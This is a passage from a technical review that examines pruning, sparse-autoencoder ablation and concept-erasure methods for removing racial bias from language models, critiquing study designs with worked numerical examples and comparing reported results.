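Pruning neurons worked better than pruning heads in every test. Pruning neurons identified in other contexts removed 37% of the bias, while pruning heads identified in other contexts removed almost none. After pruning, at least 98% of answers were still numbers within the unpruned model's range, but the researchers did not test whether the pruned model could still do other tasks.

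### Is the bias specific to each context?

Ma and colleagues infer from the falling numbers that a general correction has limited value, and argue that the companies deploying a model should therefore bear some of the legal responsibility. But the three sets also differ in size, and the cross-context set may have a weaker effect because it prunes less. A component enters the second or third set only if all nine prompts select it, and prompts about different subjects have fewer selected components in common. If each additional prompt keeps 90% of the neurons still on the list, nine prompts leave 43% of the original set, compared with 0.4% if each keeps 50%. Ma and colleagues describe the cross-context set as the one that alters the fewest components.

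The selection rule can also pick neurons that do not distinguish between Black and white names, and miss neurons that do. It selects a neuron ranked 37th out of 100 for both groups, because that neuron is in the top 40% for Black names but outside the top 35% for white names. It leaves out a neuron ranked 1st for Black names and 30th for white names, because that neuron is in both top groups. Even if the two rankings were identical, the rule would select 5% of all neurons and 35 heads. Many of the selected neurons may therefore just have happened to rank near the cut-off, and these would vary from prompt to prompt whether or not the bias did.

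The second piece of evidence for context-specific bias is that only 12% to 16% of the neurons selected in another context were also selected for purchases. Whether this overlap is low depends on what percentage of all neurons were selected for purchases, because a random set would overlap with the purchase set by that same percentage on average. If it were 14%, the observed overlap would be no better than chance. The selection thresholds would give 5% if the rankings for Black and white names were identical, and 26% if they were unrelated (40% × 65%). Since the prompts differ only in the name, the rankings are probably similar and the percentage is probably close to 5%. The observed overlap would then be two to three times what chance would produce, which would be evidence that the contexts have some neurons in common.

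*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) offers some evidence against strict context-specificity. It used three yes-or-no questions about race and problem-solving to find neurons that represent knowledge about bias, then strengthened those neurons instead of switching them off. This also reduced other racial stereotypes. But recognising a stereotype and acting on one may involve different neurons, so the result does not directly contradict Ma and colleagues.

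A fairer test would prune the same number of components in every condition. It would also identify neurons from one prompt at a time, without requiring the same neurons to turn up in nine prompts, and prune them on every other prompt. It would then compare each result with the effect of pruning random neurons.

### What random pruning can do

Ma and colleagues did not report results for random neurons or heads. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows how much this omission can matter. It examined a published method that also selects heads ranking high in one condition but not in another. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and an answer counted as unfair if it chose a group.

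Without pruning, Qwen gave unfair answers 76.2% of the time. Pruning the ten selected heads changed this to 77.5%. Pruning random sets of ten heads from the same layers gave rates from 64.1% to 100%, so a researcher who tried only one random set could have concluded that pruning reduces unfairness or that it increases it. In Llama, pruning the selected heads also failed to reduce unfairness, except in one version of the method that seemed to lower it from 70.8% to 58.2%. However, 31% of the answers in that version were unusable and were excluded from the score.

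The experiment had only 80 test questions, but it could detect an effect. When Alam pruned heads associated with fair answers instead, 21 answers across the two models changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than pruning the supposed bias heads. Removing an instruction to play a persona cut Qwen's rate of unfair answers from 96.7% to 18.0% on a similar set of questions.

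Other studies report somewhat better results for attention heads. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) replaced the outputs of the ten most biased heads with their average values, which reduced a measure of biased choices from 34% to 27%. *BiasGym* (2025) first trained a bias into each model to make the responsible heads easier to find. In four of five models, pruning heads found only with this training reduced bias more than pruning the same number of heads found only without it.

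Pruning can also make a stereotype harder to detect without changing what the model writes. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) used a classifier to detect stereotypes from GPT-2 Small's activations. Removing about 5% of the model's neurons lowered the classifier's accuracy to 50%. But zeroing the highest-ranked neurons in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B barely reduced the models' preference for stereotyped text.

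### Pruning a few neurons in the last layer

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, switched off far fewer neurons. They studied Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, a model trained on a large amount of Spanish. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in one attribute, such as "Black" or "Asian", and scored each neuron by the size of the difference in its average activation:

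score = average over all pairs of |activation for sentence 1 − activation for sentence 2|

For all 30 combinations of model, language and attribute, the average score was highest in the last layer. But each neuron's activation is the product of two intermediate values, and the scores for those often peaked in the middle layers. The score also doesn't correct for how active a layer is in general, so if neurons in the last layer have larger activations, they will show larger differences for any change of wording. Testing pairs that differ in an unrelated word would show whether the peak has anything to do with race.

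The researchers zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. In ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer, so the model should say that it cannot tell. In clear questions, the text does contain it. A positive bias score means that the errors lean towards the stereotype, and a negative score means that they lean against it. The clearest results were for religion:

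| Model | Religion neurons zeroed | Religious bias, ambiguous questions | Religious bias, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Pruning more neurons did not steadily reduce bias. The published scores for pruning race neurons combine all BBQ categories. Zeroing five race neurons in Llama-3.2-1B raised the overall score from 1.70% to 1.97% on ambiguous questions and from 1.75% to 2.05% on clear ones. Zeroing twenty changed the scores to 1.59% and 2.01%. These changes are small. Before pruning, the model's racial bias score on ambiguous questions was −1.66%, so there was no lean toward stereotypes to remove.

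Zeroing the same five race neurons could make one text less hostile and another more hostile. In a story about a Black man and a police officer, the officer's line changed from a threat to shoot him to a demand to search him. In a story about a Latino family moving house, the edited model added that the neighbours "started to hate them". Martra and colleagues attribute this to the score used to select the neurons, which ignores direction and so picks some neurons that increase bias and others that restrain it.

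Pruning had little effect on general ability. Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49% of its original performance across five tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. A small effect is expected, because even 40 neurons are only 0.03% of the total. Since pruning did not reliably reduce bias either, this result is weak evidence that bias and general ability depend on separate parts of the model.

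Martra and colleagues also conclude that each attribute has largely its own neurons. They compared the top 1% of neurons for each pair of attributes using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neurons by the number on either list. In the Llama models it ranged from 0.20 to 0.32, which they interpret as at least two thirds of each attribute's neurons being unique to it. That misreads the index. If two lists are equally long and have a Jaccard index J, the share of each list that also appears on the other is

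shared fraction = 2J / (1 + J)

The true overlap is therefore 34% to 49%. Chance would produce an index of only about 0.09, even if every neuron on both lists were in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B. The attributes share many neurons, so a correction aimed at race could easily affect religion or age as well.

Gender overlapped least with the other attributes. Its top 50 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B were also spread over 12 layers, compared with 6 to 10 for the other attributes, including race. This is the reverse of the pattern in Ahsan and colleagues' patching experiments. But gender also had the weakest signal, so its top 50 may include more neurons that scored highly by chance.

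### Why finding information does not show where to edit

Pruning studies usually assume that the best place to remove a bias is wherever the model represents it. Hase and colleagues' experiments on editing facts are evidence against this. Location mattered little even when the aim was to erase a fact or strengthen it. Across all the variants and editing methods, it explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in success. They suggest this is because layers build up information gradually, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Finding which activations carry a fact does not establish where a change will have the desired effect.

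Later research suggests that a successful edit doesn't necessarily show where the information was. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used probes to find the 16 heads, out of 1,024, that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple steering worked much better at these heads than at random ones, but when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and five of these edits were each as effective as training the whole model.

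Successful pruning is somewhat better evidence of where the bias is located than a successful optimised edit, because zeroing a head can only remove information, whereas an optimised edit can add new information. Pruning still needs to be compared with removing random components, because removing any large set could weaken a name's effect on a price.

Retraining a model can also change which components matter for a task, so earlier findings may become outdated. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 800 components of Mistral-7B that mattered for a task and trained only those. On arithmetic, this worked no better than training 800 random components, because training changed which components the task relied on. Identifying components after an ordinary training run and using them to guide a new run worked better. The attention parts changed more than the MLP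 layers. Locating components was somewhat more useful for removing factual knowledge. Training the located components to forget hazardous biology gave a forgetting score of 0.736, compared with 0.716 for random ones. If racial associations are stored like facts in MLP layers, locating components may be more useful for them than for skills such as arithmetic, but Chen and colleagues did not test race.

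### How other components compensate

The hydra effect, in which the rest of a model compensates for a removed component, can make that component look less important than it was. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) described it for whole attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it for single heads in several families of models. In an example from the second paper, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because the rest of the model makes up 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from one word to the next and was sometimes larger than the head's original contribution.

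Part of the compensation requires no other component to respond. Before computing its word scores, a model divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the stream's overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one, then

change in score = (r − 1) × original score − r × head's contribution

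If the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and r = 1.03, switching off the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.515, or about −0.2. The 3% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Martra and colleagues suggest that zeroing their highest-scoring neuron barely changed Llama-3.2-1B's bias scores because other parts of the model compensated. But that neuron is in the MLP of the last layer, so no later layer could have compensated, and only the final rescaling could have responded. A simpler explanation is that the neuron responded strongly to the change in wording but had little influence on the answer.

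Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like repair comes from components that were already opposing the removed one. They studied how four models judge whether statements are true. One was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Ma and colleagues pruned. Some components, called counterweights, oppose an earlier neuron's signal even in normal use. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to an answer's score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2, for a net effect of 3. Removing the neuron also removes the counterweight's response, so the score falls by 3 rather than 5. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 52 acted as counterweights.

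If race signals also have counterweights, removing a counterweight would increase bias, from 3 to 5 in this example. This could explain why pruning race or religion neurons sometimes makes a model more biased. Nobody has tested the idea on race, and Ahmad and colleagues studied only true-or-false judgements.

They also show that setting a neuron to zero changes its signal by a different amount in each text. Zero is therefore not a neutral value for single neurons, just as it was not for Karvonen and Marks's race direction.

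## Can sparse autoencoders find race and remove its influence?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained separately on a language model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of features called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope to turn latents on and off with fewer side effects than single neurons. If one latent represented Black patients and nothing else, turning it off would remove that information from the model's representation of a hospital note and leave the rest intact.

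### From an activation to latents and back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes a value z for each latent from the activation a, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from those values:

zᵢ = a · eᵢ + bᵢ if this is above the latent's threshold, and 0 otherwise

rebuilt activation = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ... + zₘdₘ + c

Each latent has its own encoder vector e and decoder vector d, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts all of them to keep the following sum low:

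loss = squared distance between original and rebuilt activation + λ × number of active latents

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is an open collection of more than 400 SAEs with this design, covering every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

The penalty λ might lead an SAE to gather a spread-out concept into one latent. In the four-neuron example, race was spread equally over the four neurons, along u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). With one latent per neuron, rebuilding (2, 2, 2, 2) takes four active latents, for a total penalty of 4λ. A single latent that points along u can rebuild it with a penalty of only λ. Rebuilding the activation (5, 2, 2, −1) then takes two latents, one with a value of 4 along u and one with a value of 4.24 along (0.71, 0, 0, −0.71), which might represent age. Setting the race latent to zero and decoding gives (3, 0, 0, −3), the same result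 as subtracting the projection.

Unlike a probe, an SAE learns without labels. It will have a latent for race only if one helps to rebuild activations.

### A latent for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace, who had both worked on the patching study of OLMo, looked for such a latent in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (ICLR 2026). They studied the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using *Gemma Scope* SAEs with about 16,000 latents at a middle layer of each model. They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models, recorded each latent's highest value in each summary, and trained a probe to predict from these values whether the patient was Black or white.

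In both models, the latent with the most weight responds to mentions of African American ethnicity. On its own, this latent separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model. AUROC is the same measure as Hai and Li's AUC, and guessing scores 0.5.

Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. If mentions were equally common for both groups, mentions alone could give an AUROC of at most about 0.54 by Hai and Li's formula, so the latent would have to be responding to other clues. The limit is higher if most of the mentions are in Black patients' notes, but Ahsan and Wallace don't break down the 4.3% by race.

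The passages that activate the latent most strongly confirm that it responds to more than labels. Some are about preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common in Black patients. Others are about cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and a fight with the police. A latent in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, responds to a similar mix of topics.

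The SAE could have created part of the link between Black patients and prison and cocaine, so the link may not come entirely from the model. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few latents blends concepts that tend to occur together, because rebuilding both roughly produces less error than rebuilding one perfectly. In one of the paper's simplest tests, a single latent had to cover two concepts, the second of which occurred only alongside the first. The latent included the second concept at about a quarter of the strength of the first. The paper also reported blending in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer that Ahsan and Wallace used. This blending decreased as the number of latents grew, but had not disappeared at 65,536.

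An SAE could merge "Black" with "incarceration" just because the two often appear together in its training text, even if the model represents them separately. But there is evidence, independent of the SAE, that Gemma-2-2B itself links "Black" with cocaine. When asked to invent patients with a history of cocaine abuse, it made 88% of them Black.

### Turning the latent up

To test whether the latent affects the model's answers, Ahsan and Wallace raised its value while the model read 500 accounts of hospital stays and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent:

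new value = old value + α × the largest latent value in that activation

The model had to begin its answer with the patient's race, which let the researchers check the steering.

| Model | Latent raised | Change in share rated "at risk" | Share of answers giving the intended race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Black | +0.51 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | White | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Black | +0.80 | 0.78 |
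| Gemma-2-9B | White | +0.09 | 1.00 |

These effects are large, and the model's written explanations never mentioned race. But the effects don't measure how differently the model would treat real patients. The researchers chose α on 100 other notes using the share of "yes" answers divided by the text's perplexity, which favours settings that produce many "yes" answers. If the latent also partly represents "incarceration" or "gunshot wound", raising it adds those concepts too, and they could raise the predicted risk by themselves. A paired test that stated each race in the prompt would have shown how much of the effect comes from race alone.

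The comparison with white patients is also uneven. Every middle-layer latent for "white" also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell", so the researchers took the white latents from layers 19 and 31. An edit that late leaves the model fewer layers in which to use the information for its decision. This could matter, since late steering did almost nothing in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiments. However, the white latent in the 9B model had little effect even with an α of 0.9, fifteen times that of the Black latent.

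### Invented patients and real notes

Ahsan and Wallace next did the opposite and ablated the Black latent by setting it to zero. In the simpler task, the model invented patients, as in the earlier patching study. The researchers generated 500 vignettes for each of three conditions that strongly activated the latent, and compared ablation with an added instruction to avoid stereotypes. The table gives the share of Black patients.

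| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction added | Latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Ablation reduced the share more than the instruction did every time, by an average of 34 points compared with 18. However, the researchers did not compare these shares with real patient populations, so a lower share is not necessarily more accurate.

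Part of the reduction may also come from the SAE's reconstruction error, because ablating the latent meant replacing the model's activations with imperfect reconstructions. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that using *Gemma Scope* reconstructions in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, with no latent removed, raised the loss by 0.886. That is equivalent to the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falling to 41% of its original value. The vignette test may have used a different layer and SAE, but a control with reconstructed activations and the Black latent left on would have separated the effect of reconstruction from that of removing the latent.

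For the more realistic tasks, the models read notes from actual hospital stays and answered whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. Each note came in two versions, one describing the patient as African American and one as white. A fourth task used Q-Pain, a set of written cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. The researchers measured the gap with logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

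gap = (Yes logit − No logit for the Black version) − (Yes logit − No logit for the white version)

They selected seven latents in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model whose descriptions were about race, ethnicity or nationality, and set them all to zero. The last two columns show how much this changed the difference between the Yes and No logits.

| Task | Model | Cases | Racial gap before | Change, one layer ablated | Change, five layers ablated |
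|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 437 | 0.15 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 229 | 0.18 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 100 | 0.17 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 223 | 0.51 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Pain medication | 9B | 100 | −0.20 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All five gaps are statistically significant, but most are small. If the model would otherwise be undecided, a gap of 0.15 moves the chance of "yes" from 50% to 54%, and a gap of 0.51 moves it to 62%. In the pain task, the 2B model favoured Black patients and the 9B model favoured white ones.

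The percentages measure the change in the whole answer, not in the racial gap, so a small percentage doesn't prove that the ablation failed. Suppose the Yes logit exceeds the No logit by 4.2 for the Black version and 4.0 for the white one. Removing the entire effect of race would bring 4.2 down to 4.0, a change of only 4.8%. The change in the gap is more relevant, and it shows that the ablation did largely fail. Ablation reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, about a tenth and a sixth of the original gaps respectively, and made no difference in the other three tests.

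Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the gap in four of the five tests. For cocaine abuse it overcorrected, and the model became more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

### Why ablation worked on one and not the other

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be fairly localised in simple tasks but "more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts" in realistic ones. For example, if the model represents a Black patient partly through high blood pressure, removing all the racial information would also remove information a doctor needs. None of their experiments tests this directly.

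Some evidence suggests that latents mix medical and demographic information. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) examined SAEs for three medical image models and found that many of the latents that best predict a disease are also among the best predictors of age or sex. The study did not cover race, and it notes that such mixing does not mean the predictions depend on demographics.

A simpler explanation is that race plays a different role in the two tasks. In a vignette, the model has to write the patient's race, and a latent that promotes words like "Black" acts on that choice almost directly. In the notes, race is already in the text and the answer is "yes" or "no". The researchers had also picked the vignette conditions because those conditions activated the latent. The vignettes also had a larger effect to remove. The fall from 0.88 to 0.46 is a change of about 2.2 in log-odds, while the largest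 of the logit gaps, which are on the same scale, was 0.51.

An earlier success with gender supports this explanation. Researchers had trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors using biographies in which all the nurses were women and all the professors were men, then made it fairer by ablating 55 gender-related latents. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* repeated the test and found that the ten latents closest to the input words accounted for most of the improvement. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy on balanced data, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Deleting words such as "she" and "Mrs." before training gave up to 93.7%. Ablating latents can evidently work well where the bias depends on a few words, but much simpler methods can too.

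Ahsan and Wallace may also have missed some relevant latents, because they selected latents by descriptions of what activates them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that latents chosen this way steer Gemma 2 models poorly, and that latents chosen for their effect on the output work much better. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best method either, because one concept can be split over several related latents.

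The missing white latents are a more specific problem, because the gap depends on how the model responds to "white" as well as to "African-American". If the word "white" shifts an answer, ablating latents for African American ethnicity won't remove that shift. Ablating the selected latents that respond to ethnicity in general may remove it, but the researchers found no middle-layer latent specifically for white people. Comparing both versions with a note that doesn't mention race would show which label causes the gap.

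Race information could also be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Researchers often add this error back after an ablation so that the edit changes only the ablated features. Ahsan and Wallace may have done this, because replacing original activations with reconstructed ones would normally change the logits far more than the 0.01% seen in the pain task. The small change suggests that they either added the error back or used reconstructed activations for the "before" measurement too. If they added it back, any race information in the error remained after the ablation.

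Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured such losses in 2025, in the same model and layer as the 9B test. They trained probes to detect harmful requests rather than race. An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on new kinds of requests, but its AUROC on those new kinds was 0.048 lower when it used the rebuilt activations. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training examples.

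The SAEs were also trained on the base models, while the tests used the instruction-tuned versions. This seems to matter less for general text. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs from the base model disturbed the tuned Gemma-2-9B only slightly more than SAEs trained on the tuned model itself, and the 0.886 increase in loss reported above compares with 0.863 in the base model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied an SAE from the GPT-4o base model to post-trained versions. But a latent can be missing even if the overall reconstruction is good. In the harmful-request test, further training on chat data closed about half the gap between the SAE and the ordinary probe. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that post-training changes how strongly race affects hiring decisions, so it may create race-related features that a base-model SAE was never trained on. *Gemma Scope*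 includes SAEs for the tuned 9B model at layer 20, so this would be easy to check.

Repeating the ablation in five neighbouring layers hardly changed the results. This is evidence against the idea that the next few layers restore what the first edit removed. The other explanations remain possible, because the extra SAEs could miss the same information as the first one.

Incomplete latents seem the most likely explanation for much of the failure. Karvonen and Marks used a direction computed from labelled examples to remove most of the racial gap from decisions about long, realistic résumés, in models including Gemma-2 27B, so realistic text alone doesn't make race inseparable from everything else. Medical notes may be different, which could be tested by applying that edit to the same notes. If the edit closed the gap without changing the diagnoses, the failure would be due to the SAE. If it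 also changed the diagnoses, entanglement would be the better explanation.

### How well autoencoders isolate concepts

Because nobody has a list of the concepts that a real language model represents, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them, including the type used in *Gemma Scope*, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. African American ethnicity may appear often enough in web text to get its own latent, but a particular stereotype about Black patients with fibroids probably does not.

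The researchers then trained SAEs on real activations, including those from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, while holding some components at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on the interpretability of their latents (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The automatic descriptions that Ahsan and Wallace used to find race latents have a similar weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found that such descriptions often score about as well for language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, as for trained models.

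A latent's description can also be accurate for one kind of text but not another. The public label for one Gemma-2-2B latent is "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responds to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another model rewrite the descriptions based on clinical text.

The standard benchmark for removing unwanted associations is unreliable too. It trains a probe on data in which, say, all doctors are male, ablates the latents most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that some SAEs scored worse on it the longer they trained. On artificial data with known features, better SAEs tended to score lower when the test ablated many latents. A developer who used this score to choose an SAE for debiasing could easily pick a worse one.

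Even a latent with an accurate description may not have the expected effect. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, while turning up features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues ablated 744 stereotype-linked latents in Gemma-2-9B one at a time. This reduced bias in only 58% of the measurements, and no latent had a stable effect across social categories. They did not select any latents for race, but the result suggests that latents responding to a stereotype don't necessarily promote it.

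SAEs have been more useful for noticing unexpected patterns. Smith and colleagues used a latent for question marks to discover that only the harmless requests in their data contained questions, so a probe could have relied on question marks instead of harmfulness to tell the requests apart. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find similar flaws, so an SAE may not be necessary even for this. Ahsan and Wallace also did not have to suspect the link between Black patients and incarceration in advance, and a paired test can establish whether it changes the model's answers.

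## Would erasing race from a model make it fair?

Most of the edits described so far fell short at least partly because they missed some of the information about race or changed other things along with it. A separate line of research, concept erasure, aims to remove an attribute completely and prove that it is gone. It has produced exact guarantees, but only for some of the ways a model could recover race. Even complete erasure would not make every decision fair. In one experiment, a model became less biased when researchers strengthened its representation of race.

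### Removing an attribute one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The nullspace of a linear classifier is the set of vectors that it scores as zero. Projecting an activation onto the nullspace deletes everything the classifier relied on. The method has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations.
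2. Project all the activations onto the classifier's nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the largest group.

The researchers tested INLP on GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. Ten rounds of INLP lowered its accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 rounds lowered it to 49.3%. Deleting ten directions that people had chosen, such as the difference between "she" and "he", only lowered it to 80.7%.

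*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that deleting a single direction, the difference between the two groups' averages, hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP does and disturbs the other words less. A classifier's direction usually differs somewhat from the difference between the averages, so each round of INLP leaves part of the signal for the next. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many directions gender takes up, which Ravfogel and colleagues put at dozens to hundreds.

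### The condition for perfect linear erasure

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that one direction is enough for two groups. If a linear probe has weights w and a constant b, then

average score of a group = w · (average activation of the group) + b

When all groups have the same average activation, every linear probe gives them the same average score. The researchers proved that equal averages are necessary and sufficient for perfect linear erasure, meaning that no linear probe trained with a standard loss can do better than giving everyone the same score. Erasing race in this way for four racial groups takes at most three directions, far fewer than Nguyen and Tan's 500.

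Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. The next table adapts an example from the paper to four people from two groups.

| Group | Original activation | Second number set to 0 | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| A | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
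| B | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The original averages are (0, 1) for group A and (0, −1) for group B, so they differ only in the second number. Setting that number to 0 makes both averages (0, 0), with an average squared change of 2. The second number can be partly predicted from the first, which is unrelated to group. LEACE uses this to rebuild part of the second number, so its average squared change is only 1.

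Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to every layer of a language model, a method they call concept scrubbing. They worked through the layers in order, fitting each eraser on activations that the earlier erasers had already edited. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes what later layers compute. When they scrubbed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from LLaMA-7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random directions instead had no effect. They did not try concept scrubbing with race.

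### What linear erasure leaves behind

A model can still encode race when the groups' average activations are equal. For example, if group A's activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. Yet multiplying the two numbers in each activation gives 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. A linear probe cannot multiply them, but a language model's MLP layers are nonlinear and could learn to do something equivalent. With real GloVe word vectors, a small neural network still recovered the words' gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP had reduced the linear classifier to guessing.

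Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had already warned that debiasing can hide an attribute without removing it. Two earlier methods had greatly reduced gender bias in word vectors by the usual definition, but the distances between the supposedly neutral words still revealed gender. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated some of these tests after INLP. The words no longer formed male and female clusters, but professions that had leaned towards one gender still had many neighbours that had leaned the same way. The correlation between a profession's original lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Part of this pattern may be harmless, since "chemist" belongs near other science words whichever gender they had leaned towards, but removing what remains would also change what the words mean.

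Erasing nonlinear traces is much harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes it as largely an open problem, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier methods offer only limited guarantees. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) developed a method that removes nonlinear traces gradually and tracks how much useful information is lost with them. The loss was smaller in representations from more capable models. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting an erased concept without destroying useful information, unless its designers know in detail how the data were generated.

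Later layers can also make an attribute easier to extract again. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) measured how easily a probe could extract gender from biographies at each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models. Gender became harder to extract over most of the layers, until it was harder to extract than from a network with random weights. It then became easier again, and was easiest in the last layer. Later layers can't add information about a person's gender, so the earlier layers must have held it in a form, or at a token, that the probe missed. Some debiasing methods increased the gender information inside the models while reducing bias in their outputs.

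Removing the cues from the text instead leaves proxies in place. Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. A classifier predicted gender from vectors that summarised the documents, with an AUC of 0.996. After language models were used to neutralise names, pronouns, titles and other signals, the AUC was still 0.812.

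### Three definitions of fairness

Whether erasure would be desirable depends on what "fair" means. Three common definitions are:

- **Demographic parity:** the same share of each group receives a positive decision.
- **Equal treatment:** two cases that are identical except for race receive the same decision, which is what a paired test measures.
- **Equal error rates:** the model makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. In medicine, this means missing the same share of ill patients and wrongly flagging the same share of healthy ones.

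These definitions can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose a model ignores race and refers every patient with a certain symptom of a disease to a specialist. The disease is twice as common in group A, and it also causes the symptom more often in that group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Ill patients | 40 | 20 |
| Ill patients with the symptom | 32 | 12 |
| Healthy patients with the symptom | 6 | 8 |
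| Patients referred | 38 | 20 |
| Share of ill patients missed | 20% | 40% |
| Share of healthy patients referred | 10% | 10% |

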